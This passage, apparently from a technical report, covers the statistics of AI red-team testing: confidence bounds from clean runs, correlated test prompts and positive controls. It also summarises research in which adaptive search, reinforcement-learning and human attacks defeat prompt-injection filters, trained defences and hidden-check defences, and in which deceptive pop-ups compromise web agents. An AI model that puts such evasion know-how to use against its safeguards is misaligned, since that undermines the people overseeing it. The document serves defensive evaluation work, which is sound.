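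The same bound applies to false refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens AI-generated genetic designs for hazards, reports no refusals in 288 legitimate research requests and an upper bound of 1.03% on the false refusal rate. The office assistant's limit is 1 wrongly blocked task in 100. A run of 288 tasks with none wrongly blocked would be just too short to show that the assistant meets this limit, but 299 would be enough.

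The 0.57% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so the rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.57%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a clean run can't show that the rate is above zero. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so a 95% confidence level doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

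Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior knowledge can matter. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new X-ray dye and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. If doctors start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, the comparable figure falls to 0.11%.

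They also warn against using the upper bound as if it were the actual rate. A screening test had produced no false positives in about 13,000 newborns when it flagged one author's daughter. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their own informed estimate. The "conservative" figure made a real illness look less likely. It could also make a real attack look less likely if a security team used it to judge the first alert from a filter that had never raised a false alarm.

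Outsiders are likely to dispute the prior behind a security claim. Engineers who have proved properties of the permission check may expect very few leaks, while a sceptical customer may not. Both can use the number of tests and the bound, so the company should publish those even if it also reports a more optimistic estimate.

### How far a clean run should shift belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much more someone should trust a system after a clean run. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a corporate research lab. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and a reader can check it by hand.

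Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one, and usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the run provided no evidence, and smaller ratios are stronger evidence of safety. For 520 tests and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who gave each rate a 50% probability before the run should now give the elevated rate about 44%.

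The table shows how many clean tests Kaur's formulas require. The second row gives the chance that a system with the elevated rate still produces a clean run, which Kaur calls false certification.

| What a clean run should do | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of an elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
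| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many tests. If testers can run at most N tests, there is therefore a rate below which even a clean run of all N can't shift the odds by the required factor. When the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, that limit is approximately:

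lowest informative rate ≈ 2 × ln(required factor) / N

Kaur treats 100,000 tests as the most that is feasible. A run of that size with no failures can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can cut them tenfold only if that rate is above about 1 in 22,000.

The required factor depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds of an elevated rate must fall a hundredfold before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean tests at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

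The figure of 100,000 is a judgement about budgets, and some testers could run more. The number of really different tests is probably harder to increase.

Kaur's limit also applies only to counting passes and failures, and other methods get more information from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to produce a forbidden output, even when that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities they find grow predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines steering, which pushes a model towards chosen behaviour, with standard statistics for rare events. These methods depend on assumptions that plain counting doesn't need, but counting may require too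 many tests to be practical when failures are very rare.

### When one failure outweighs a clean run

Kaur shows that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a run with one failure, depending on the failure rates being compared. Suppose that exactly one of n tests fails and that the elevated rate is twice the acceptable one. The failure doubles the odds of the elevated rate, but each of the n − 1 passes lowers them slightly. A run with one failure and a clean run of the same length shift the odds by equal factors, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about 0.69/n. That rate is 0.13% for 520 tests and about 0.0007% for 100,000 tests.

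The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 tests into changes in the odds of an elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | After a clean run | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divide by 13.7 | divide by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divide by 3.7 | divide by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divide by 1.3 | multiply by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divide by 1.03 | multiply by 1.9 |
| 0.001% | divide by 1.003 | multiply by 2.0 |

According to Kaur's abstract, a clean run outweighs a single reproduced failure above the crossing point. This is true of the size of the shift each result produces, but it can mislead because both results may shift the conclusion in the same direction. At a rate of 1%, testers would expect about five failures in 520 tests, so seeing only one is evidence that the rate is lower. A clean run is stronger evidence of the same thing. In 520 tests, a single failure counts against the system and is still outweighed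 by a clean run only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

The table supports the common intuition when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a run of 520 tests with no failures barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them.

The comparison also concerns only rates. Kaur treats whether the system can produce the failure at all as a separate question. If a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a failure that isn't real, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 100, whereas a clean run hardly changes them. Kaur rightly warns against comparing that 100 with the 0.77 from the clean run, because only the 0.77 concerns the failure rate.

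### Similar tests count for less than their number

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but testers often write a few dozen attacks and then reword them. If the assistant ignores a fake note from the finance department, it will probably ignore most rewordings of it too, so each rewording adds less information than a new attack would.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which the survey researcher Leslie Kish described in 1965. For equal groups of m similar tests, it is approximately:

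design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). Tests within a group are no more alike than any others if ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, every test in a group gives the same result, so the whole group provides only as much information as one test. The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect.

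Suppose the 520 planted documents are 52 originals in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the run is equivalent to about 274 independent tests, and the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound of 1.1%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group and gives a bound of about 0.8% in this example. If ρ were 1, the run would be equivalent to 52 tests and the bound would be 5.6%.

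Adding more versions of the same attack helps less and less. The formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a group is never worth more than 1/ρ independent tests. With a ρ of 0.1, a thousand rewordings of the same note are worth less than ten different attacks.

Real values of ρ can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, gave four models the same 120 prompts five times each. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, the questions came in groups of about 45 built from the same rule, and ρ averaged 0.896. Accounting for this grouping increased the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. Neither study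 concerns security, but rewordings of the same attack form similar groups.

Testers can't estimate ρ for a clean run from the run itself, because every result is the same. They have to use a run that includes failures, perhaps on an older version of the assistant or one they have deliberately weakened.

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, where Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were bad. Readers can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts draw such a response, but they can't estimate the share of responses that are bad, which is closer to what users experience.

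### Benchmarks and common failures

Kaur argues that critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless are overcorrecting, and the arithmetic supports this for common failures. If a control fails on 1% of independent tests, a benchmark of 520 tests will almost certainly expose it, and a run with no failures justifies cutting the odds of such a failure rate more than tenfold. Keeping the chance of passing a control that fails at this rate below 5% takes 299 prompts. Of the eight public suites Kaur examined, seven had more than that.

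The number 520 comes from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests that are far from independent tests. According to *HarmBench* (2024), they cover only 58 different behaviours. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another one. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large set of maths problems. If the duplicates added nothing, a run on AdvBench with no failures would leave an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, and it wouldn't meet even the weakest of Kaur's standards at a rate of 1%.

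Other collections contain fewer near-duplicates. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harmful queries and found 162 that were effectively unique. Treating all 200 as independent would make the margin of error too narrow by a factor of only 1.11.

A control that fails one time in ten would pass all 58 of 58 independent tests only about 0.2% of the time, so even a test set that small can catch it. DeepSeek-V3.1's results in Marshall and colleagues' biology test showed that failures this common still occur. Benchmarks can reliably identify models that fail this often, and would very likely catch a regression of that size.

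Comparing two versions of a control is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have 80% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the power is 22.6%, so the test would miss that drop more than three times out of four. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the eight suites had enough power to detect a halving.

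Kaur compares the eight suites only by their number of prompts, which shows little about their quality. One of the suites measures false refusals, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also assumes the failure rates, because developers publish few real ones.

### Why a whole adaptive campaign is one trial

A skilled red-teamer who sends 100 messages bases each one on how the system answered the last, so the messages are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

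If three testers each run a week-long campaign against the assistant and all fail, they have completed three trials, even if they planted 2,000 documents between them. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

The company's own claim has this problem. It concerns an attacker who spends up to 40 hours and $2,000 preparing, then plants their best text. If the company runs 520 tasks with a text that one tester prepared, it mostly learns about that text. Testing the claim as written, with a fresh attacker for each of 2,995 tasks, could take about 120,000 hours of preparation and $6 million. The company would do better to claim a leak rate for a stored set of attacks, which it can test in large numbers, and to state separately how many independent campaigns failed.

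Campaigns can still provide strong evidence, because each one may be far better than a single prompt at distinguishing a weak system from a strong one. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is weak fall ninefold (0.1/0.9). Kaur calculates that, at a rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much.

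A high success rate against weak systems isn't enough, however. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of strong systems, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5 (0.1/0.15), and five failed attempts together are worth slightly less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. These rates are invented to show how the formula works, and Kaur has no measurements for real campaigns. (One of Kaur's captions describes the gap between the two kinds of campaign as two orders of magnitude, but the figures in the table give a factor of about five per campaign.)

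### Checking that the tests could find a failure

The assistant might also pass 520 tests because the tests are broken. Perhaps the planted documents never reached it, or the program was searching the wrong server's log. A positive control checks for this by running the same procedure on a system known to be vulnerable.

*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that build the software around coding agents, uses positive controls in individual tests. In one test, an agent's file-reading tool must not follow a link to a file outside its permitted folder. As a positive control, the benchmark opens the same link with a different tool to confirm that the outside file is readable. If it isn't, the first tool's failure to read the file doesn't show that the tool blocks such links, and the benchmark records the test as failed even though the forbidden content never appeared.

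For the office assistant, the testers could switch off the permission check and use a model that hasn't been trained to resist injected instructions. If the planted documents still cause no leaks, the test is faulty. Otherwise, the testers can count how many of the leaks the harness records. If it records 150 of 200 known leaks, or 75%, the bound from the clean run rises from 0.57% to about 0.76% (0.57/0.75), because the harness would have missed a quarter of any leaks that occurred.

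Even clumsy attacks may work on an undefended assistant, though, so the testers also need a control whose weakness is about as hard to find as the weaknesses they worry about. They could restore the old permission check that compared file names and ignored contents, then see whether their attacks exploit it.

*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a control of this kind. The researchers planted a weakness in data from an agent benchmark and measured how often their method detected it. With a sample size of 200, the method picked out the right pattern in 92.1% of trials and confirmed it in 70.1% of those, for an overall detection rate of 64.6%. A clean result from this method would be weak reassurance on its own, because the method misses a real problem of that size about a third of the time. The researchers describe the test as a diagnostic on the same random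 seed, not a fresh validation, so the true detection rate could be lower.

Kaur argues that without a measured success rate on a positive control, nobody can tell how much a clean result shows, and says that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the rate. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of methods for steering models, similarly argues that when a model fails an audit, the result means nothing until someone has shown that passing is possible. The success rate on strong systems is harder to measure, because the testers would need a system they already know to be safe. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, the rate measured on the reference model may also be too high for the real target.

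### The bound covers only the situations tested

A clean run limits the failure rate only for the kind of tests that the testers ran. If all 520 documents arrived by email, the bound of 0.57% applies to email but not to calendar invitations. Suppose one planted document in ten arrives by invitation in actual use. The overall leak rate could then be as high as 10.5%, if 0.57% of the emails and all of the invitations leaked. More email tests would barely reduce that figure, but a few dozen invitation tests with no leaks would reduce it substantially.

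In a 2026 publication on AI evaluation, the US standards agency NIST estimates benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy separately. Executive Gov describes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. No formula can extend the result to a population that the questions don't represent.

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, which is unsurprising because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare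 them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Testing each route separately fills some of the gaps but creates a smaller statistical problem. If the company runs 520 clean tests on each of ten routes, it can quote a bound of 0.57% for any one of them. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong could be about 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the company has to raise each bound to about 1%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) develops corrections for cases where many kinds of failure are possible and none has yet occurred.

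The company can use its mail records to estimate how often documents arrive by each route and weight the results accordingly. But those weights reflect past traffic, and an attacker who learns that invitations are the weak point will send only invitations.

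## Attackers who adapt to the defence

A leak rate is an average over the attacks in a test, but real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Suppose an outsider could plant any of 1,000 texts where the office assistant will read them. One text makes the assistant leak a file half the time, and the other 999 never work. With a text picked at random, the assistant leaks a file in 0.05% of tasks, which is within the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. A run of 520 tasks with random texts would finish without a leak about 77% of the time. But the attacker in the company's claim can practise on their own copy of the assistant. They will find the text that works, plant it, and get a file in about half of the tasks they target.

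An attacker who knows how the controls work can get past them sooner by trying only texts they are likely to miss. Attackers design or tune an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test, whereas they write a static attack beforehand and never change it. Many defences that do well against static attacks fail against adaptive ones. Researchers documented this pattern in image classifiers years before they saw it in chatbots.

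### The precedent from image classifiers

By 2018, researchers had published many defences against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered photographs that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each defence's designers claimed that it withstood an attacker with full access to the classifier.

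Seven of the nine defences relied on disrupting the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change a picture to mislead the classifier most. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others used so many stages of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Standard attacks failed because they follow the gradient, and the designers took this as evidence of robustness.

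But the misleading pictures still existed, and Athalye and his co-authors found them by replacing the unusable steps with a smooth approximation and averaging over many random draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed partly. The designers of one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy under the best attack they tried. The new attack reduced that accuracy to zero. The two defences that held up both trained the classifier on adversarial images, and the better one classified only 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

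Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient, such as random guessing succeeding where a directed attack fails. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on a spoiled gradient.

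*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of designers who ran adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and his colleagues got around all thirteen recent defences they tested. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

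Many designers had tested their defences with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. For example, one detector looked for pictures whose classification changed when it added random noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce pictures about which the classifier is either unusually confident or unusually uncertain. They built an attack that avoided both extremes, and the detector caught none of the resulting pictures. Another defence misclassified even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong.

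An evaluation can include an adaptive attack and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that research on language models had neglected this lesson. Most designers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection were testing them on stored collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search tools on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences of four types:

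- **Prompting defences** add to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful replies.
- **Training defences** teach the model to resist by training it on example attacks. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters** scan text for attacks. These were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
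- **Secret-knowledge defences** rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden key to repeat and treats the input as unsafe if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, they probably came from something it read.

The four families of attack all used a search loop like a fuzzer's. Gradient attacks used the model's weights to choose which words to change. Reinforcement learning trained a language model to propose attacks more like those that had scored well. In the search attack, one language model rewrote promising candidates and a second graded the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth family consisted of attacks by people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in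 prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

Nasr and his co-authors tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work, and used gradients only against RPO. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

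Eight of the defences protect agents against prompt injection in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier. The table covers the seven that can be added to any model and gives results for two models. The static attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
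|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The paper's most striking contrast between static and search attacks is for the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. It reports static success rates as low as 1% and search success rates above 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resists injection and let through only 5% of static attacks without it. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time against the same combination, so the gap is real for that model. On Gemini, however, Spotlighting did very little even against static attacks.

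The GPT-5 Mini results show a different problem with static tests. The template never worked on this model, even with no defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, so it could be used to measure whether a defence helped. Spotlighting reduced the success rate to 47%, and PromptGuard didn't change it. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

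The researchers also compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search attack succeeded on 69%, and the contest participants together succeeded on 100%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each combination while the search attack ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The humans' advantage therefore came largely from many people starting independently, and the researchers expect that more runs would also improve the search attack's results.

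The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. The rate for one Gemini model was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, though a filter is unlikely to help attackers. Who took part and how often they submitted may have affected the rate as much as the defence did. The reported rate for GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter is 0.0%, which is consistent with the claim that people beat every challenge only if there were a few successes and the rate was rounded down to zero.

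### How far these results reach

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day isn't truly secure. A company could fairly reply that its own claim specifies a smaller budget (the next section discusses cost as a measure), but the search attack used little of its budget. Against Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, and the office assistant's attacker could easily send that many in 40 hours.

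The access these attacks assume matters more. The search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt when it targeted a filter, whereas the office assistant's attacker sees only outputs. The contest results partly address this objection, because participants found hundreds of successful attacks on the filters without knowing that a defence might be in place.

Readers can't use the success rates to rank all twelve defences. The researchers followed each designer's own test procedure where they could, so the defences faced different tasks, attacks and definitions of success. The table's results are more comparable because they come from one benchmark. They suggest PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% with no defence.

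Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Many people who attack a chatbot probably paste in something they found online, and a static test measures protection against them reasonably well. A developer can present the result as evidence of that protection, but not of protection against someone who keeps trying.

The twelve defences leave out an important type, "plan-then-execute", in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in that text can change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Still, the paper doesn't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

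Later work has begun to test defences built into the agent's structure. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence. Some of these injections defeated such designs, and the attacks were generally more successful when the defence used a language model to make decisions at runtime. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for attacking controls on an agent's actions, and leaves open whether the strictest controls would withstand these attacks.

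Other researchers have found the same gap between static and adaptive results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Static attacks rarely succeeded against these three, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

Static tests can also lead developers to choose a defence that is weaker against an attacker who adapts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods, ACT and BCT, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better against static attacks, but attackers trained separately against each version of the model succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

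Adaptive attacks don't always have high success rates, though. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that campaigns of 50,000 attempts using disguised requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An adaptive tree search, which keeps developing its most promising attacks, succeeded 5.02% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Adapting still helped the attacker a great deal, but these rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reported for older models and different tasks. Part of the difference between the two Claude models arose because Fable 5 refused more often, answering 56.1% of the adversarial prompts compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. After the researchers accounted for this, the rates were closer, at 9.7% and 12.1%.

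### Web agents and deceptive pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extended adaptive testing to agents that use websites. The researchers placed pop-ups on copies of pages from ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions. The button's destination was in the page's code but not on screen, so a defence that examined only screenshots couldn't detect where it led.

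The researchers combined six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten websites to make 180 pages for each of two types of agent. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also get a list of the page's buttons and other elements. The researchers ran every page three times and checked separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action, which they called a compromise. They took the results from page addresses, recorded actions and server logs, so they didn't need a language model to judge them.

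The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but didn't have its weights. A language model revised the pop-up's wording and parts of the page's appearance after each failure, for up to ten rounds per page. It couldn't change the user's task or the button's destination.

Averaged across the defences, adaptive attacks compromised browser-use agents 91.99% of the time and computer-use agents 91.87%. It is hard to tell from these averages how much adaptation helped, because the original pop-ups had already compromised undefended agents 89.3% and 92.0% of the time, and most defences barely reduced those rates. The table shows four defences and includes results for VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the harmful task.

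| Defence | Browser-use: VPI-Bench pop-ups | Browser-use: new pop-ups, fixed | Browser-use: new pop-ups, adapted | Computer-use: new pop-ups, fixed | Computer-use: new pop-ups, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained page detector | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
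| DeAction, which checks actions against the user's task | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which shows the agent examples of caution | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard shows the clearest effect of adaptation. It stopped most of the fixed pop-ups, but the attacker's success rate rose to about 80% after at most ten rounds of revision. WARD-2B stopped every VPI-Bench pop-up but missed nearly all of the researchers' new ones, even before the attacker revised them. Its failure came from the new pop-up design, and feedback added only a few percentage points to the attacker's success rate. An attacker who studies what a defence can't detect is also adapting to it, even if the attack never changes afterwards.

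Some of the smaller increases may not come from evading the defence. Three detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pop-ups, so the attacker had nothing to evade, yet revising the pop-ups still raised compromise rates by about five to seven points on browser-use agents. The revised pop-ups were probably more persuasive. The researchers didn't report adaptive results for undefended agents, which would have shown how much of each increase came from greater persuasiveness.

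Pages that compromised one agent often compromised others. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised their main agent in at least two of three runs, then tested them on agents that used two other models but had the same defences. Average compromise rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%.

The main agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so agents that run on larger models might resist better. The same model wrote the attacks, and a stronger one with more rounds might succeed more often. The compromise rates slightly overstate the harm, because any agent that typed something into the fake sign-in page counted as compromised, even if it hadn't revealed a real password.

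### Working rules for adaptive tests

**Testers should know how the defence works.** The search attack succeeded against MELON on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 76% of the time when given no information about the defence, and 95% when given a full description. Attackers can learn about a defence from published papers, former employees or patient probing, so a developer shouldn't count on secrecy. If the company believes secrecy protects the office assistant, it can have one team attack with the design documents and another without them. The difference between their results estimates how much protection the company would lose if the design became known. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that designers spend time attacking their own defences by hand, because designers are often best placed to find the weaknesses.

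A search that fails after ten attempts may succeed after fifty, so testers should plot success against effort and continue until the curve flattens. Nasr and colleagues found that it usually flattened after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that running several searches in parallel would help more than extending one. Testers should also use different kinds of attack and include human attackers. They should keep the static attacks too, because *AutoDojo* did worse than the static attack in a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak.

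A real attacker can choose the best method for each target, and the reported result should reflect that. Suppose testers have three attacks on the office assistant, and each works on a different third of the tasks. If they report only the best single attack, the success rate is 33%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each task succeeds on all of them. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the strongest attack's result on each case before averaging.

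Retraining a detector on the attacks used to test it can make the test results misleading. Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD-2B detector on their own attack pages, and compromises fell to zero. But the retrained detector also raised alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for browser-use agents and 38.9% for computer-use agents, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers didn't report a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so the zero shows only that it recognises pages like the ones it trained on.

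Training on attacks can still be worthwhile. Both image defences that survived in 2018 used it, and Nasr and colleagues note that it works best when the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends testing the finished defence with a new adaptive attack, as well as with held-out attacks like the office assistant's 20 variants, to find weaknesses that the training has created.

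The office assistant's company could divide its testers into two teams. The engineers would see everything the first team finds and use it to improve the controls. The second team would attack only the version the company intends to release, with full knowledge of how it works, and would attack again after any further change.

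## Measuring resistance by success rates, attempts, hours and money

The claim about the office assistant covers an attacker who can spend up to 40 hours and $2,000, so the company needs to know whether defeating its controls takes more than that. It can't tell from a success rate alone. Testers have begun to count attempts, hours and dollars as well, and a control can look strong by one of these measures and weak by another.

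### What a success rate estimates

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. But as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers usually report the share of goals an attacker achieves, where each goal is one forbidden request. There are at least two ways to count them:

```
one-try rate   = requests whose single reply counts as a success / requests tested
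best-of-k rate = requests with at least one success in k replies / requests tested
```

Chouldechova and her co-authors treat either rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define it, testers must specify what counts as success, the mix of requests, and attack conditions such as the number of tries. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if each rate estimates its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one lacks conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

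One team of jailbreak researchers reported that its method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG, an older method that searches using the model's weights. Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings and counted only the most harmful of the 392, while GCG got one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, at least one of 392 replies will succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

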